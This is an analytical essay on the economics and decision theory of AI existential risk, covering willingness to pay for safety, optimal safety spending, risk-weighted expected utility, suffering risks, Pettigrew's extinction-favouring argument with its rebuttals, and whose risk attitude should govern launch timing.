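Weinstein, Shepard and Pliskin (1980), in *The Economic Value of Changing Mortality Probabilities*, concluded that there is no single value per life saved, because what people will pay to reduce a risk of death depends partly on how high that risk already is. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call one reason for this the "dead-anyway" effect. People who will probably die soon have little use for their money, so someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly all they have on a small chance of a cure.

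Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, give a simple formula for a person with no heirs and no insurance. Let π be the chance of survival, u the utility of surviving with their present wealth, and u′ the utility of one more dollar. Death has a utility of zero. A slightly higher chance of survival adds u times the increase. Each dollar they pay costs them u′, but only if they survive to miss it, so the expected cost is π × u′. The most they should pay, per unit of extra survival probability, is therefore

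willingness to pay = u / (π × u′)

US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess small risks. If we take that as the value of u/u′, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth about $103,000 to someone facing a 3% risk and $10 million to someone facing a 99% risk. But few people have $10 million, and the formula holds only for small payments, since each dollar people give up makes their remaining dollars more valuable to them. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "high-payment" effect, and it can outweigh the dead-anyway effect.

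The best-known illustration is a question about Russian roulette, which Steven Landsburg's *Another Rationality Test* (The Big Questions, 2011) credits to the economist Richard Zeckhauser and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Suppose you are forced to play with a six-chamber revolver but can pay to have bullets removed first. By this reasoning, you should pay as much to remove both of two bullets as to remove one of four, though most people would pay more in the first case. Removing both bullets raises the chance of survival from 4/6 to 6/6, and removing one of four raises it from 2/6 to 3/6. Both changes multiply the chance by 1.5, so in each case it is worth paying until the utility of surviving has fallen by a third.

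In the AI gamble, this means that cutting the risk from 67% to 50% is worth the same share of the prize as cutting it from 33% to zero. With risk weighting, the two cuts are still worth the same, as someone with k = 2 would give up 56% of the prize for either one, instead of 33%. The usual answer to the roulette question therefore needs some other explanation. *Zeckhauser's roulette*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that a player who could have removed every bullet and didn't would die knowing that paying a little more would have saved them, while a player with four bullets risks death whatever they pay.

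The argument assumes that people place no value on money they leave behind, but most people have someone they would like to leave it to. Breyer and Felder show that heirs can reverse the effect. If a family depends on someone's salary, a dollar may matter more after that person's death than before it, so a higher risk makes that person less willing to spend savings on safety. They describe the evidence on people's behavior as inconclusive. Gerking, Adamowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction*, found that parents would pay more to reduce a risk of heart disease when the risk was lower to begin with. But that study was about illness rather than death, and people who are ill can still spend their money.

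The formula fits human extinction better than it fits ordinary deaths, because extinction would leave no heirs and insurance would not work. An annuity, for example, normally pays survivors from the savings of people who have died, but there would be no survivors.

Pratt and Zeckhauser think governments should correct for the dead-anyway effect, which is that people at high risk of death will pay more for safety because they probably won't live to use the money. A government spends taxpayers' money, and most taxpayers will live to use theirs. This is a good argument about hospitals, but it has less force for an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, since every taxpayer faces the same risk.

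The more important factor is when people would otherwise have spent the money. Someone who expects a launch in ten years with a 99% risk of doom has little reason to protect their pension, but still has good reason to care about this year's food and rent, which they will enjoy however the launch turns out. The dead-anyway effect therefore applies to savings and future wealth, but not to present consumption.

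### How much should people spend on AI safety?

In his earlier models, Charles Jones asked whether people should accept the danger of AI at all. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that somebody will build it and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He uses the same value of $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is 5% to 6% of output a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of a year's output, largely because people stayed at home to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He grants that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

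That calculation gives the value of removing the risk, but money may not be able to remove it. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of, say, ten years, and at the end of it they face a single risk of doom. They should keep spending on safety until

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption today. On the right side, −δ′(x) is how much one more dollar of safety spending lowers the risk, and βV is the discounted value of people's future life if they survive. People pay out of income they would have enjoyed before the danger arrived, so there is no dead-anyway effect. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth the same to them whether the risk starts at 99% or 3%.

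In Jones's main case, the risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. On average, people should spend 8.1% of output a year. They should spend at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and nothing in 33%, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

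These results, from the March 2025 working paper, conflict with the $100,000 figure. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, and at $10 million per life that reduction is worth about $33,000. The model seems to mix units, because it measures spending in decades of income but the value of a life in single years of consumption. That makes life ten times too valuable relative to money.

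The repair is simple. With a ten-year period, Jones's answer for any given risk is really the answer for a risk ten times as high:

| Risk of doom without safety spending | Best spending each year for ten years, with the units corrected |
|---|---|
| 1% | nothing |
| 2.6% | 1% of output |
| 5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 23.2% |

People who put the risk above about 2.6% should still want to spend at least 1% of output a year, and many of the researchers who have given estimates put it well above that. At a risk of 1%, the case depends on how much spending lowers the risk. Spending 1% of output for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by roughly 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's assumptions, it would lower the risk by only a third of that. But he assumes that spending a full year of the country's output would remove just a quarter of the total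 risk, and it isn't unreasonable to hope for more.

Caring about future people also strengthens the case. If people value one future generation as large as the present one, Jones takes the value of survival to be three times as high. With the units corrected, people should then spend about 2.7% of output a year even at a 1% risk.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. If such an event killed at least five billion of nine billion people, the average American would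 have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The AI figure may overstate the risk of dying, because it includes disasters that people survive. At $10 million per life, a programme that cut this 1% risk by a tenth would be worth $10,000 to each American.

Shulman and Thornley object mainly that arguments from the far future "overshoot". Such arguments imply that, because losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would never agree to that. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis limits how much governments should spend, and Shulman and Thornley think following it would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by almost as much. Separately, they think governments should fund projects that mainly help later generations,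 such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, as far as present voters are willing to pay for them.

### Why curvature can raise or lower safety spending

A more curved utility function makes people more likely to refuse AI, but in Jones's model it also makes them spend less on safety. At a 10% risk, with the units corrected, optimal spending on safety falls from 21% of output with no curvature to 18% at γ = 1, 16% at γ = 2 and 14% at γ = 3. It falls because people pay for safety out of their present income, and each further cut in consumption hurts more when utility is more curved. Jones fixes the value of a life at $10 million whatever the curvature. If he let it rise with the wealth that AI brings, high curvature would reduce spending further, because extra wealth would add less to the value of surviving.

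Growiec and Prettner find the opposite. They ask what share of consumption people would give up, every year forever, to have safe AI instead of risky AI. With γ = 1, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, a planner acting for humanity would give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% risk of immediate doom. With γ above 1, the planner would give up almost all of it.

The 87.5% figure again assumes that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive. If they consume ten times the minimum, the same formula gives 71%, which is still very large. But the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because when consumption grows by 30% a year, people who give up 87.5% of it reach any given standard of living only about seven years late. They would be miserable at first, living on an eighth of what they consume today, but after a couple of decades they would be far richer than anyone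 is now.

This also explains why curvature has opposite effects in the two models. In Growiec and Prettner's model, most of the payment comes from people who are already extremely rich. If utility has a ceiling, those people are so close to it that losing nine tenths of their consumption barely affects them. More curvature increases the utility people lose by paying for safety now, but reduces the utility they lose by paying out of future riches. Since safety research has to happen before the launch, Jones's model is closer to the decision that governments face, unless they can borrow against the future.

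Growiec and Prettner also say that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid a risk of doom of about 2% once AI has taken control. They misleadingly present this as the result for Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the risk. LeCun puts the overall risk of doom below 0.01%, and they reproduce his estimate by assuming only a 0.5% chance that AI ever takes control. It doesn't follow that someone who agrees with LeCun should give up 10% of consumption today.

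### Large spending without unlimited sacrifice

A ceiling on utility limits how much people can gain from AI, but their present lives are still worth a lot to them. With Jones's curve for γ = 2, the utility of a year can never exceed 7, and the average American already gets 6. Suppose this person faces a risk of immediate doom, can remove it by giving up a fixed share of consumption for life, and gains nothing else from AI. The most they should give up is:

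| Risk removed | Share of consumption worth giving up for life |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0006%, or less than 50 cents a year |
| 1% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 75% |

Someone with this utility function would make large sacrifices to remove a 10% risk and almost none to remove a one-in-a-million risk. Even to escape certain death, they would give up no more than six sevenths of their consumption, because under this function life on less than the remaining seventh is not worth living.

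The limit also holds when the prize is a longer life. On the version of Bostrom's utility curve that has a ceiling, 40 years of life already give about 15% of the maximum utility, so life after a successful launch can be worth at most about seven times as much, however long it lasts. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth at most 7% of the value of those 40 years, and cutting it by one in a million is worth at most a couple of hours. Without a ceiling, a long enough life after AI would make the one-in-a-million cut worth all 40 years.

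These limits apply only to people counting their own lives, since a ceiling on the value of all future generations could be far higher.

### When people fear making no difference

Suppose a donor can fund a project that lowers the risk of doom from 20% to 19.99%. The project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone, and otherwise makes no difference to whether people survive. With eight billion people alive, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Many donors would still rather pay for mosquito nets, and they might explain this by saying they are risk-averse.

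*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) points out that this explanation works only for a particular kind of risk aversion. A donor can be averse to bad outcomes for the world, or to the possibility that their own money achieves nothing. The first kind often strengthens the case for preventing doom, because doom is the worst outcome for the world in this example. The second kind weakens that case, because a small project will almost certainly make no difference.

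The two attitudes lead donors with the same k of 2 to value the project very differently. The first donor applies k to the number of people who survive, and values the project at about 1.3 million lives. This is more than under expected value, because the project makes the worst outcome less likely. The second donor applies k to the number of people their own donation saves. This gives the chance of success a weight of one in 100 million, so the project is worth only 80 lives to this donor, who would rather save 81 people for certain.

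(The first donor doesn't always value safety more than expected value does. At a 99% risk, the same reduction would be worth about 16,000 lives to them, because doom is then the normal case and survival is the long shot.)

Researchers who compared charities in 2023 found a similar split using more realistic figures. Without any risk aversion, a fairly safe project to reduce extinction risk did about 2,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria nets, if its effects lasted tens of thousands of years. With moderate aversion to bad worlds, it did about 400 times as much. With moderate aversion to making no difference, it was worse than doing nothing, because such projects may backfire and this attitude gives extra weight to the possibility of doing harm. The malaria nets scored almost the same in all three cases.

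Greaves and colleagues argue that the second attitude can't come purely from wanting the world to be better. In a version of one of their examples, a coin toss decides how many people survive a disaster:

| People who survive | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Donor does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Donor funds A | 20 | 10 |
| Donor funds B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose a donor must choose between two options, A and B. Under A, there is an even chance that 10 or 20 people survive. Under B, there is an even chance that 10 or 21 survive, so B is better for the people in danger. But A always saves ten people who would otherwise die, while B saves either nobody or 21. A donor who strongly dislikes making no difference chooses A.

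Someone might reply that the donor has done nothing wrong, since A still saves ten people. Greaves and colleagues accept that people may have other reasons for wanting to make a difference, such as wanting a meaningful life. They claim only that this isn't benevolence, but many donors who choose this way believe they are simply trying to do the most good. *Better difference-making views* describes several ways to revise the attitude that may avoid such results, but notes that most of them could favour long shots even more strongly than expected value does.

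Aversion to achieving nothing causes more trouble when many people share it. Suppose there are 100 possible safety projects, exactly one will prevent doom, and nobody can tell which. Each of 100 donors can either fund one project or save a few lives for certain. A donor who funds a project has a 99% chance of achieving nothing, so if all the donors are averse enough to that, they all save the few lives and nobody prevents doom. A single foundation with the same aversion and enough money for all 100 projects would fund every one, because it would then be sure of making a difference.

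## What if extinction is not the worst outcome?

Risk-averse rules guard against the worst outcome. So far we have assumed that this is extinction, which is why more risk aversion has usually meant more caution about AI. But a future could be so miserable that it would be better if nobody lived in it. If such a future is possible, a risk-averse person has reason to guard against it first, and extinction is one way to avoid it.

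If lasting misery is worse than extinction, a person who follows maximin would choose certain extinction over a future with a one-in-a-trillion chance of lasting misery, because maximin judges each option only by its worst possible outcome.

People who study such outcomes call them suffering risks, or s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of a large project, suffering that powerful agents inflict on purpose, and suffering that arises naturally, which could happen without AI. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that these risks are about as severe and as probable as extinction, and that superintelligence could either cause them or help prevent them.

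### Four futures and two charities

Pettigrew shows that moderate risk weighting is enough to reverse the case for preventing extinction. In the model, which appeared in *The Monist* in 2024, a donor can keep their money or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund works to prevent extinction. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity within a century. There are four possible futures:

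| Future | What happens | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10 billion people at a time live superbly for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | Life goes on for long but is mediocre, or is happier but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | 10 billion people at a time suffer for a billion years, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

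One unit of value is a year of extremely happy life, and Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. The Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Foundation raises it by the same amount. The other three futures gain or lose probability in proportion to how likely they already were.

Under expected value, giving to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion years of happy life, while saving 100 young children from a fatal disease would add only about 7,000. But for a donor with a k of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation is the best choice, doing nothing comes second, and the Happy Future Fund is worst. This donor isn't unusually timid, since someone with a k of 1.5 would accept the example gamble at a 91% risk of doom.

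### Why the ranking reverses

Preventing extinction makes both extreme futures slightly more likely. Since they are equally extreme, what matters is how much weight each gets:

| k | Weight on the happy future | Weight on the miserable future | Change in score from preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | +1 billion |
| 1.2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 8.3 million | +110 million |
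| 1.4 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 7.1 million | +1.4 million |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 6.7 million | −9 million |
| 2 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 5 million | −18 million |

As k rises from 1 to 1.5, the weight on misery increases by only half, while the weight on the happy future falls more than 300-fold. This is because risk weighting raises the chance of the best outcome, here one in 100,000, to the power k, but multiplies a small chance of the worst outcome by roughly k. So the donor turns against preventing extinction mainly because the happy future loses almost all its weight.

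The reversal comes roughly when the happy future's probability, raised to the power k, falls below the miserable future's probability. The donation changes both probabilities by the same small percentage, which changes the happy future's weight by k times that percentage. The factor of k appears on both sides and cancels, so the condition uses the plain probability of misery. In this model, the reversal comes at a k of about 1.4, because 1/100,000 to the power 1.4 is one in 10 million. The precise threshold is about 1.41, because the middling future still counts slightly in favour of survival.

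### Is the rule to blame?

Pettigrew offers this as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice, and thinks the conclusion must be wrong without being able to say where the argument fails. The 2022 draft by Pettigrew lists the premises, so a reader can look for the faulty one. Morality requires people to follow the correct decision rule. That rule is risk-weighted expected utility. They should apply it to moral value, using their own attitude to risk, and for a moderately risk-averse person it then favours the Quiet End Foundation. (Another version of the argument uses the risk attitudes of everyone affected.)

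An obvious reply is that the result discredits the rule. Buchak's theory is appealing in large part because it fits the choices of sensible, cautious people. But hardly any of them would end humanity to avoid a one-in-10-million chance of dystopia when a wonderful future was 100 times as likely. Anyone who treats the theory's fit with ordinary caution as evidence for the rule should count this mismatch against it.

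Maximizing expected value also has implications here that are hard to accept, such as sacrificing 100,000 people for a reduction in risk that will almost certainly achieve nothing. People may also recoil from the Quiet End Foundation because they don't measure the future by adding up pleasure and subtracting pain. A happy future might contain great art and science, which would make it better than its pleasures alone, while nothing comparable would make a miserable future worse than its pain alone. In the model, such goods restore the case for preventing extinction if they make the happy future nearly three times as valuable at k = 1.5, or about nine times as valuable at k = 1.6.

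Pettigrew doubts that the survival of intelligent beings is valuable in itself, however they live, because we value people for what they can do, such as love one another and create things, and in the miserable future they never get to do it. Counting animals and artificial minds doesn't strengthen the case for survival either, since a long future would contain more of them suffering as well as more of them happy.

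In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, the response printed after the article, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) describe another strange result of the rule. Suppose there are two planets, ours and one nearby. There is a 30% chance that civilisation becomes a dystopia wherever it survives, and a 70% chance that it becomes a utopia. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. Someone with k = 2 scores this gamble at −2 for one planet, so they would rather have both planets empty. Humanity can die out now, or it can wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet too, and then die out.

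Dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting seems better for someone who dislikes the gamble, because it might stop the gamble on the other planet. Waiting halves the chances of both a utopia and a dystopia, but the utopia's weight falls to a quarter, from 0.49 to about 0.12, while the dystopia's weight falls only from 0.51 to 0.28. A person who only wanted to prevent suffering would wait, so this rule does not express a concern for suffering very well.

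### Reducing misery directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that even a very risk-averse donor shouldn't hasten extinction, because there are better ways to prevent misery. The donor could work against permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war or poverty. Under any attitude to risk, shifting probability from a miserable future to a middling or happy one is better than shifting the same amount to extinction.

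In the model, the Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and lowers the chance of misery by about one in a trillion. The increase in extinction risk is about ten million times the reduction in misery risk. A project that lowered the chance of misery by the same amount and changed nothing else would be better for every donor.

Pettigrew anticipates part of this reply. If the Happy Future Fund spends some of its money on improving the future, the Quiet End Foundation can too. In one variation, both charities make the happy future about twice as likely and the miserable one less likely. The Fund is then the better choice for a donor with k = 1.7 only if misery becomes about five times less likely, and for a donor with k = 2 only if it becomes nearly ten times less likely. But both charities in this comparison also change the risk of extinction, and a donor could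 instead spend everything on improving the future. Forethought argues on other grounds that many projects can influence the long-run future without changing existential risk.

An attempt to bring about a quiet end would also probably fail. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh report that the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement expects to fail because the plan needs everyone to comply. Involuntary routes, such as a great war or reckless AI development, could leave survivors in a worse world. In the model, the attempt stops reducing misery if one ten-millionth of the probability it moves goes to the miserable future instead of to extinction, and no real project could be that precise.

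### How much depends on the probabilities?

Pettigrew finds that for k of 1.5 or more the result survives large changes in the probability of extinction and in how much a donation achieves. It is much more sensitive to the probabilities of the two extreme futures, as the model shows if we change them and leave the values alone:

| Probability of the happy future | Probability of the miserable future | k above which hastening extinction ranks higher |
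|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | About 230 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 7.7 |

If misery is 100 times less likely than Pettigrew assumes, the argument fails for any plausible level of risk aversion, because the value of the middling future alone outweighs the misery. In the last three rows, the happy and miserable futures are both more probable than in the original model, but the happy one is still 100 times as likely as the miserable one. A doner who gives the happy future an even chance needs a k of 7.7 to prefer extinction, and someone with that k would trade a coin flip for 100 years of life for about six months guaranteed. Optimistic longtermists can therefore be quite risk-averse and still want to prevent extinction. The argument is strongest against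 those who think a wonderful future is unlikely and worth pursuing only because it would be so vast.

The same reversal can happen without risk aversion. If the miserable future were more than about 100 times as bad as the happy one is good, expected value under the original probabilities would favour the Quiet End Foundation.

### Adding misery to the AI gamble

Suppose that AI could also keep people alive for 1,400 years in misery, each year as bad as a year of successful AI is good. This outcome counts as −1,400 years. Suppose too that the risk of doom is 20% and that refusing still guarantees 40 good years. The highest chance of misery at which people should accept is then:

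| Rule | Highest acceptable chance of misery |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 39% |
| Risk weighting, k = 2 | 19% |
| Risk weighting, k = 3 | 11% |
| Maximin | 0% |

With k = 3, a person who would accept a 69% risk of doom if misery were impossible should refuse a 20% risk of doom combined with a 12% chance of misery. On the person-affecting view, the chance of misery is a real argument for refusing. Without AI, even a terrible life would end within decades, but medicine that could give people 1,400 good years could also prolong misery for that long.

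On the impersonal view, misery could also continue if people refuse to build superintelligence. A dictatorship could last for many generations, and factory farming could continue indefinitely. Bostrom notes that a world without superintelligence still has "widespread suffering among humans and animals", and that successful AI might relieve it. But he sets aside the moral status of digital minds as too "arcane" for that analysis, and they could matter a great deal here. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that artificial minds, if they are sentient, could suffer when people create them carelessly. They could far outnumber humans.

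Two invented cases show how much depends on where misery is more likely. Let a good future with AI be worth 100, a modest future without it 10, doom 0 and lasting misery −100:

| Misery is more likely if people | Outcomes of launching | Outcomes of refusing | Choice under expected value | Choice with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 65% good, 20% doom, 15% misery | 99% modest, 1% misery | Launch (50 against 8.9) | Refuse (−11 against 6.7) |
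| Refuse | 2% good, 97% doom, 1% misery | 95% modest, 5% misery | Refuse (1 against 4.5) | Launch (−3.0 against −5.7) |

In the second case, the risk-averse person launches an AI that will almost certainly kill everyone, and the person who goes by expected value refuses. The risk-averse person launches because extinction would prevent the misery that might follow a refusal, and they give almost no weight to the 2% chance of success. This is the same reversal as in the two-charities model, and it is just as hard to believe.

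Maximin gives no answer in either case, since both options could end in equally bad misery. It would forbid launching if misery could follow only a launch, and require launching, even at a 99.99% risk of doom, if misery could follow only a refusal.

If somebody will launch AI anyway, the possibility of misery also affects the value of making it safer. Suppose that 1% of the futures in which AI doesn't kill everyone are miserable, and that they are as bad as the others are good. Cutting the risk of doom from 99% to 98% then makes things worse for anyone with a k above about 2.1. At 99%, a good future is very unlikely, as it is in the charity model. Cutting the risk from 99% to 3% is an improvement unless k exceeds about 32, and cutting it from 3% to 2% is an improvement even for someone with a k of 100. So someone with a k of 3 could consistently oppose a cut from 99% to 98% but welcome one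 from 99% to 3%.

Safety work might also turn some of the risk of doom into a risk of misery, for example by making AI obedient enough to serve a tyrant. With k = 3 and no prior chance of misery, the move from 99% to 3% is still worthwhile if the chance of misery afterwards is below about 19%.

Nobody has settled whether launching advanced AI or refusing to launch it carries the greater risk of misery. The answer depends on whether AI systems can suffer, whether an AI that took control would keep people alive, and whether a lasting tyranny is more likely with advanced AI or without it. The 2023 survey of AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) doesn't help much, because its question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. Of two researchers who both answered 5%, one might have been thinking of a future with nobody left and the other of billions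 of people living in permanent subjection.

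## Whose attitude to risk should decide?

A few companies and governments will decide whether and when to launch transformative AI, and everyone else's lives will depend on the result. In the example gamble, a leader who goes by expected value would accept up to a 97% risk of doom, while one with a k of 2, who gives bad outcomes extra weight, would accept up to 83%. Buchak thinks both attitudes can be rational. That may justify leaders in gambling with their own lives, but it doesn't follow that either may apply their own attitude to eight billion other people.

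### A default of caution

Under Buchak's Risk Principle, which Mogensen quotes, someone who chooses for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it. If they don't, they should assume the most cautious attitude "within reason".

Buchak's example is an acquaintance with an injury that could be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat completely relieves a spasm but makes a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice leaves mild pain if it is a pulled muscle and moderate pain if it is a spasm. If we don't know how the person feels about risk, she thinks we should use ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Nobody could then reasonably complain that we took too big a risk with them.

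The principle covers choices for one person, but Buchak extends it to future generations, whose attitudes nobody can know. She thinks that when a choice mainly affects a large group of future people, we should give the worse consequences much more weight than the better ones. She uses this view to defend strict climate policies.

Buchak also suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. A 50% chance of doing better then gets a weight of one sixth. This corresponds to a k of about 2.6, which makes the break-even risk in the example gamble 75%. The prize is so large that even a leader who assumed everyone alive was as cautious as they could reasonably be would launch at a 70% risk of doom, if the only alternative were never to launch.

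### The roped climbers

Pettigrew proposes a weaker principle for groups, and illustrates it with climbers roped together on a mountain. Their leader reaches a section where a fall would drag everyone down and badly injure them. She has no time to consult the others, but she knows them well. No climber wants to reach the summit or dreads injury more than the others do, but some are more risk-averse. Most would go on, and a minority would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm people, the preferences of the more risk-averse should get more weight than their share of the group.

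Letting the most cautious climber always decide would go too far. If one climber in a hundred would turn back at the slightest danger, it is hard to believe that the other 99 must give up the summit every time. Pettigrew's rule avoids this by averaging everyone's R, the function that turns probabilities into weights, and counting cautious people's functions more heavily.

Under this average, the group is surprisingly willing to take long shots. Cautious people give a small chance of success almost no weight, so most of the weight the group gives it comes from the boldest members. Suppose half the average comes from people with a k of 1, whose break-even risk is 97%, and half from people with a k of 3, whose break-even risk is 69%. The group's break-even risk is then 94%. If the cautious people supply nine tenths of the average, it is still 79%.

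The same effect undermines Pettigrew's argument that risk-averse morality favours hastening extinction. In his model of four possible futures, a donor with a k of 2 ranks extinction above survival. But if everyone else has a k of 2 and risk-neutral people supply more than about 2% of the average, the group favours survival. They would need to be only about 4% of the population, even if each cautious person counted double. (Averaging the values of k instead would let the cautious majority win.)

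### What does respect for other people's caution require?

Mogensen's objection is that Pettigrew applies people's attitudes at the wrong point. Suppose a chooser can leave two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, as they are or toss a coin for them:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | Afryea 5, Beom-seok 5 | Afryea 5, Beom-seok 5 |
| Toss the coin | Afryea 11, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 11 |

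One method is to add up everyone's welfare in each outcome, then apply an attitude to risk to the totals. The total is 10 without the toss and 11 with it, however the coin lands, so even a very cautious chooser tosses the coin. The other method is to work out what each option is worth to each person, given their own attitude to risk, and add up those values. If both people have a k of 2, the toss is worth 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each of them, which is less than the 5 they already have, so the chooser doesn't toss the coin.

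Pettigrew uses the first method. He accepts that it can override what everyone affected wants, but replies that any plausible way of maximising total welfare would do the same here, since the coin toss is certain to raise the total. Mogensen argues that nobody can justify the toss as respect for Afryea's and Beom-seok's caution, because both would refuse it. He doesn't claim that tossing the coin is wrong.

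A second example shows that the problem doesn't depend on adding up welfare. Mogensen arranges the prizes from the Allais choices so that, whichever ticket is drawn, two options give the same pair of prizes and differ only in who gets which. On any impartial view, the outcomes are then equally good. Yet both people prefer the same option when they apply their own attitudes to risk to their own prospects. A chooser who defers to them must therefore care about something besides how good the outcomes are. This is a problem for the utilitarians Pettigrew is arguing with, though not for someone who thinks morality is about justifying our actions to each person.

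When the choice is between launching AI now and never, the two methods agree if everyone has the same attitude and the same prospects, because everyone lives or dies together. But they disagree about how long to wait. If k is at Buchak's limit of about 2.6, the risk today is 50%, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a planner who adds up the population first waits about 17 years and launches at a risk of 8%. A planner who asks what would be best for each person waits about nine and a half years, almost the same as under expected value, because this method also gives extra weight to ordinary deaths. If Mogensen is right that respect for people requires the second method, respecting their caution barely lengthens the wait.

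Future people are harder to include, because whether they exist depends on the choice. Mogensen argues that a person has no level of welfare in an outcome where they never exist, so no gamble that includes such an outcome has a value for them. If the chooser counts only people who are certain to exist, respecting others' attitudes to risk gives almost no guidance about the long-run future. Some philosophers instead give non-existence a welfare of zero, a view Mogensen does not find credible.

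A third option is to work out each person's prospects on the assumption that a given population exists, and then weigh the possible populations against each other. Mogensen shows that this method can give badly wrong results. In an example with three equally likely states, one gamble scores 6.67. A second gamble is the same except that it adds a person in one state, whose life is worth living. Nobody is worse off, but the second gamble scores 4.55. The score is lower because the extra person makes two states contain the same population, so the method combines them and counts the uncertainty about each person's welfare differently.

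Mogensen concludes that no known rule both respects the attitudes of people who are sure to exist and gives acceptable answers when the population can vary. Buchak's principle is therefore much better suited to choices about people alive today than to choices about the survival of humanity.

### Should the chooser ignore risk attitudes altogether?

Someone could accept all this and conclude that a moral chooser should maximise the expected total good, whatever the affected people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew acknowledges that a person might use a cautious rule for their own life and still think that expected value governs moral choices. Mogensen cites a related point from the philosopher Johanna Thoma about Buchak's theory. Because the theory separates attitudes to risk from how good each outcome is for a person, it is unclear why someone who cares only about good outcomes should defer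 to those attitudes.

This view still leaves room for some caution. If people value their later years less than their earlier ones, the total good already includes that. With Bostrom's typical curve for the value of years of life, a chooser who is neutral about total good accepts a risk of doom of up to 93%, instead of 97%. But under this view, the chooser may not give doom any extra weight beyond that.

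The coin toss gives no reason to be neutral about launching AI. It shows that a chooser who cares about the total should accept a guaranteed increase in it, but a cautious chooser who adds up outcomes across people first would accept that increase too. Launching AI puts the total itself at risk. Neutrality is also awkward because a neutral chooser would launch at a 95% risk for everyone's benefit, even if everyone on Earth had a k of 2 and considered 83% the highest risk they could accept.

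### Who gains from an early launch?

People also differ in what they have to gain and lose. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure. We can see the effect of age and illness by putting different lifespans into his timing model, with research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year:

| Years left without AI | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait if the risk is 50% today |
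|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | none |
| 10 | 99.3% | 4 months |
| 40 | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 96% | 12.7 years |

Everyone in the table goes by expected value, so the differences come entirely from how long they can expect to live. Nearly all the disagreement is about when to launch. The best choice for someone with 60 years left is to wait 12.7 years, but someone with one year left would almost certainly die before that wait ended.

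Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this priority shortens the best wait, because the worst off have less to lose and are less able to wait for better odds. He reports that the average person in a poor country has fewer years left than the average person in a rich country, even though poor countries have younger populations.

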